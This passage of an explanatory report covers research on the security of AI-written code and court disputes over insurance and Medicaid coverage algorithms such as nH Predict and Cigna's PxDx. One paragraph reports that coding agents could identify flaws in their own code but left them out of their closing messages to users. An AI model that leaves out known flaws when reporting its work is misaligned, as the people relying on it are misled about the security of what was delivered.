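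*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a much lower figure from real projects. Schreiber and Tippe examined 7,703 public files that developers had attributed to AI tools and found a detectable flaw in 12.1% of them, with the highest rates in Python. Benchmark designers choose tasks where a security mistake is likely, while many ordinary files do nothing sensitive. A refund feature is probably closer to the benchmark tasks.

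The code already in a project also affects how secure an AI agent's new code is. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents identical tasks in two versions of the same project, one where similar code elsewhere in the project was secure and one where it was insecure (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*). On 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time in the secure version and 42% in the insecure one. The average gap across five models was 35 percentage points.

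The effect was smaller for web applications, which are more like a billing program. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, secure neighbours raised the share of correct and secure programs by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4. This modestly supports using good templates. Bad templates are a risk because an LLM may copy their flaws into the code it adds.

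The agents could often recognise their own mistakes but rarely reported them unprompted. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to review its flawed C and C++ code, it identified the flaw 76% of the time, although it had not mentioned the flaw in any of its closing messages to the user. Programmers should therefore ask for a review as a separate step.

That step will not catch everything. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had eight models review 265 past code changes that had introduced real flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but gave the wrong explanation, so a hospital that counted every flagged file as a caught flaw would overestimate its protection.

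A specialised security tool may find more or fewer flaws than the same model in an ordinary coding tool. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer, while Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 points more on the changes it completed, at about ten times the typical cost.

PCI DSS permits automated review without setting a minimum detection rate. Averaged over the eight models, the reviewers found nearly three in four memory-safety flaws but only about half of the logic errors. The flaw that let one patient open another's bill is a logic error, so a person should check for logic errors even if an AI reviewer has approved the code.

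## What have disputed denials shown about rules and predictive models?

Outsiders rarely learn how coverage software works until somebody challenges its results. Several challenges have now gone far enough to test whether readable logic protects patients when an insurer or public programme refuses or cuts their care.

| System | What it does or did | How outsiders learned about it | Outcome so far |
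|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict (UnitedHealth) | Predicts how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility | Journalists, then a lawsuit | Lawsuit continues |
| PxDx (Cigna) | Compares each bill with a list of accepted diagnoses | Journalists, then a lawsuit | Lawsuit continues |
| UMR's claims rules | Rejected some emergency claims by diagnosis code | A federal investigation | Settled |
| Arkansas home-care algorithm | Sorted people into groups with set hours of care | Lawsuits | A judge ended its use |
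| Idaho budget formula | Estimated each person's care budget | A lawsuit | A judge found it unlawful |
| WISeR (Medicare) | Uses AI in reviewing requests for 13 services | Journalists and a records lawsuit | Pilot continues |

### A prediction about recovery time

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. That July, UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his stay in a skilled nursing facility because it considered further days unnecessary. His family appealed several times and lost, then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died almost a year later, according to Payerchin (2023), in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

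His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The lawyers also want to represent other Medicare Advantage patients. The case concerns nH Predict, a predictive model from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients.

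The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let these predictions override doctors, and that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so any such target probably applied to averages across many patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026) attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents. Potter is a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

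UnitedHealth denies these allegations. In 2023 it told Payerchin that the tool was a guide for families and caregivers and did not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a process in which about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors. According to the memorandum, only these physicians deny care, and they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

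The same memorandum describes a less direct use of the prediction. Care coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue, but they make the final choice of review dates.

The timing of a review can greatly affect how long coverage lasts. Suppose the model predicts a stay of 17 days, and the coordinator schedules a review for day 16. Without the prediction, she might have scheduled it for day 23, and the patient would have had another week before anyone considered ending coverage. Even if the medical director applied Medicare's criteria carefully and never saw the prediction, it would still have affected how long the plan paid. A decision record that began with the director's review would leave out this effect, so the record should also include the reason for the review date.

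### What does the 90% figure measure?

The complaint begins by alleging that nH Predict has a 90% error rate and that UnitedHealth knows it. Many people have since repeated the figure as if it came from a test of the software.

The basis for it appears later in the complaint. The plaintiffs allege that more than 90% of denials are reversed through internal appeals or hearings before federal administrative law judges. This figure covers only denials that patients appealed, which may be very different from the rest. The plaintiffs make the allegation "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove from direct knowledge.

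The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have looked again at the other 99,800. The 90% figure is therefore compatible with an error rate anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those 99,800 denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But losing an appeal does not prove that the denial was right. Lokken's family lost their appeal, so a calculation based on reversals would count his denial as correct.

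The 0.2% comes from a different market. The complaint cites an analysis of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act in 2021, not Medicare Advantage. Potter gives more relevant figures for 2023, when Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million prior authorization requests. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals:

3,200,000 × 0.12 × 0.80 ≈ 307,000

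Insurers therefore reversed, or had to reverse, nearly one in ten of all their denials. Some reversals may have happened because a doctor supplied documents only on appeal. Even so, about 300,000 reversals in a year are better evidence of a problem than the 90% figure, though they cover every insurer and every kind of software.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the allegation about reversal rates. The company adds that the allegation seems to rest on data from the whole Medicare Advantage market, not only UnitedHealth's plans.

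Even an accurate reversal rate for UnitedHealth would not measure the model's error. nH Predict estimates the length of a stay, so a tester would compare its predicted days with the days patients needed. The actual length of stay would be a poor substitute for the days needed, because some patients leave when the insurer stops paying.

### Did automation double the denial rate?

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reports that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Post-acute care is care after a hospital stay, such as rehabilitation.

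UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation at the time, including some through naviHealth, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*. A company spokesperson replied that the report mischaracterised UnitedHealthcare's clinical practices and ignored CMS criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

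The timing is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that automation caused the increase. naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019, before the period covered by all three figures, so they include no earlier rate for comparison. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for hospitals and nursing facilities. UnitedHealthcare may also have changed its criteria or staffing, or received a different mix of requests.

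The figures also differ from Lokken's case because they cover requests for permission to begin care, while his insurer stopped paying during a stay. UnitedHealth says its medical directors have never relied on nH Predict to deny a prior authorization request. It also says care coordinators have not used the tool in any part of those reviews since May 2023, which suggests they did use it in some way before then.

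Comparisons with other insurers do not settle the question. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS denied requests for post-acute care about three times as often as requests overall, and Humana did so more than 16 times as often. Potter notes that Humana also used naviHealth's tool. But insurers have a financial reason to scrutinize expensive care whatever software they use.

A better test would run the same past requests through the process as it worked before and after automation, which is easy with fixed code. If a model only informs people's decisions, the insurer would have to ask reviewers to decide the past cases again, some with the prediction and some without it.

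After inspector general reports on post-acute denials, two senators also asked UnitedHealthcare, CVS and Humana for records, according to *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Lokken* because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents state that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, and the court will consider whether the company kept that promise, not whether Lokken needed more care.

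This limit affected what the plaintiffs could obtain. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins on 9 March, gave them much of what they had asked for, but not the program itself.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Documents on how it works, its goals, and whether it was designed to replace doctors' decisions | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
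| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Money | Projected savings on post-acute care | The companies' overall revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the staff who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Denials | Names of staff who helped decide to end coverage for 300 patients | The same names for every patient in the proposed class |

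Elkins withheld the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the contract claims. She did not rely on trade secrecy. Her reasoning makes sense for this dispute because the code could show how the model predicted a 17-day stay, but not whether a doctor deferred to that prediction.

The plaintiffs need evidence about people instead, such as what the medical directors saw, how long they spent on each case and what happened to staff who disagreed with the model. They could also check how often coverage ended on the predicted date. A close match would be suspicious but not conclusive, because a good prediction would often match an independent doctor's decision too. The most useful cases would be those where the chart showed the patient was not ready to leave on the predicted date.

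The order covers policies and training from January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practice before and after. The Senate figures do not allow that comparison.

The order came almost 28 months after the lawsuit began. UnitedHealth had produced nearly 55,000 pages by February, and in May the court gave it more time to produce the rest (Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026)).

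In August, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the change on 1 September and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, according to its *Scheduling Order* (2026).

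Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to certify a class, and an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved, since Georgetown Law's list of filings includes a further scheduling order from 18 September. No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict as the plaintiffs allege.

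Three people who sued in their own names in the April 2024 amended complaint had died by September 2026, and their estates have replaced them as plaintiffs. Full disclosure, even if a court orders it, may come too late to help a patient who needs care now.

### Denials signed in batches

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", used a much simpler method. Cigna kept a list of the diagnoses it accepted for certain tests and procedures. When a doctor's bill arrived, the software checked whether the patient's diagnosis code was on the list for that procedure. If it was, the software could approve payment; otherwise, it sent the claim to a Cigna doctor to deny.

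This is fixed code with a lookup table, and anyone with the table could trace a result in seconds. But few patients knew about it until March 2023, when ProPublica published an investigation based on company documents and interviews with former employees. It reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, all the denials would take about 100 hours of doctors' time:

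300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

A doctor cannot read a chart in 1.2 seconds, and ProPublica reported that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Each denial could therefore be traced correctly to the code and carry a licensed doctor's name even though nobody had considered the patient.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, that speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from receiving care. This is a fair distinction between PxDx and nH Predict, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

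Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Their complaint alleges that doctors denied claims at about one a second, and Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026, according to Potter. Cigna says PxDx is not AI, which may matter under state laws that regulate only AI. But that doesn't rebut the allegation about human review, since a doctor can approve a simple rule's output as carelessly as a model's.

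The US Labor Department's case against UMR, owned by UnitedHealth, also concerned explicit rules. UMR handles claims for more than 2,000 employer plans that pay their own claims. In a lawsuit filed in July 2023, the department alleged that UMR had used diagnosis codes alone to deny emergency-room claims, and had for a time denied every claim for urine drug screening without checking whether the test was medically necessary.

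A diagnosis code is the wrong basis for deciding many emergency claims. Suppose a woman goes to hospital with chest pain, fearing a heart attack, and doctors diagnose indigestion. The plans had to consider whether a reasonable person with her symptoms would have sought emergency care. A rule based only on the final code rejects her claim because the code is for indigestion.

UMR disputed the allegations and later settled for about $20 million. The rule was simple, so the fault would have been easy to demonstrate, but a patient who received one denial could not have known that thousands of others had received the same one. Federal investigators could see the pattern because they had the power to demand UMR's records.

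### The wrong version in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for helpers who visit disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups based on their answers to a long questionnaire and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours.

The change greatly reduced some people's care. A 2018 investigation by The Verge described Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose weekly help fell from 56 hours to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain why. State officials defended the algorithm as more objective than nurses' individual judgements.

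Legal Aid of Arkansas sued on behalf of people who had lost hours. During the litigation, its lawyers obtained details of the algorithm and questioned the people responsible for it. According to The Verge, two mistakes came to light:

- The state's software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes.
- The program handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong result, usually too few hours.

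These errors were in explicit rules, so the lawyers could compare the program with the intended method and show exactly what was missing. Recording the code version and running a few test patients with each condition through it might have revealed both errors before the system went into use.

The state did not find the mistakes in time to prevent the cuts. In May 2018, more than two years after the system began, a judge stopped the state from using it because officials had not followed the required procedure for adopting the rule, not because of the errors. If officials had given proper public notice, the state could have corrected the two mistakes and kept an algorithm that still gave Dobbs too little help.

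### Rules kept as trade secrets

Around 2011, many adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho found that Medicaid had reduced their care budgets. When they asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, and a federal judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

Experts found that the main fault in the statistical formula was its data. The state had built it from past records after discarding about two-thirds of those it collected because they were incomplete or obviously wrong. In 2016, four years after the lawsuit began, the judge ruled that the budget system was arbitrary and violated people's right to due process.

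The disputes support the case for explicit rules, but such rules help outsiders find errors only if outsiders can see them. Once outsiders had the Arkansas rules, they could identify a missing condition and name the people it affected. To examine the Idaho formula, they needed statisticians and the original data. With nH Predict, even reading the source code would not settle the question before the court. But the readable rules in Arkansas, and at Cigna and UMR, were as easy to keep from patients as a model would have been, and they produced large numbers of disputed denials or cuts before anyone outside could examine them.

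The *Lokken* plaintiffs similarly allege that employees refused patients' and doctors' requests for nH Predict reports and called the information proprietary. UnitedHealth Group denies this.

A company may have good reason to protect a model that cost a great deal to develop. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for a six-week threshold or a list of accepted diagnoses, because the plan is supposed to tell patients which criteria it applies. A court can also protect a trade secret and still let the patient's expert examine the code under a confidentiality order, or have the company run test cases chosen by the patient's side.

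A disclosure rule that covered only source code would have helped Lokken's family very little. They would have needed the prediction for him, the date of each review and the evidence the medical director read. A patient whose claim was denied under PxDx would have needed only the row for her test and the time the doctor spent on it.

### Medicare's current pilot

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorization, but in January 2026 a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) began requiring it for 13 services in six states. Private companies use AI to help review the requests. The government chose these services because it considers them prone to fraud or misuse, according to *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026).

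Tahir describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had travelled to Oklahoma City every quarter for an injection for his back pain. In February he made the two-and-a-half-hour trip and learned on arrival that he now needed approval. He returned about a month later for the injection, bringing his total travel time to ten hours. The clinic then wanted him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he has not gone.

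Doctors and patients told Tahir that the pilot had been "horrendous" so far and full of red tape. Federal officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud, control costs and protect patients from unnecessary or unsafe care. CMS also says that licensed clinicians, not software, decide any request that does not meet Medicare's criteria.

That answer addresses who issues a refusal, but not a delay like Curry's. He would have needed approval even if people had reviewed every request by hand, so his story does not show that an AI model made a mistake. To find the cause of the delay, an investigator would need to know when the clinic sent the request, when the reviewer asked for more information and when each side replied. A trace of the coverage rule would not include those times.

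CMS pays the companies a share of the money the reviews save, so they earn more when Medicare pays for less care. CMS adjusts the payments for quality, but auditors should still check a random sample of refusals.

Outsiders still know little about the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS under the Freedom of Information Act on 25 March 2026 for records about the pilot. Kit Walsh, one of its directors, warned that using an algorithm to make treatment decisions can cause unwarranted or discriminatory delays and denials (EFF (2026)).

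The act applies to federal agencies, so the public can use it to request records from them but not from private insurers. But it exempts trade secrets and confidential business information. The lawsuit might therefore produce contracts, instructions and test results without revealing the companies' code.
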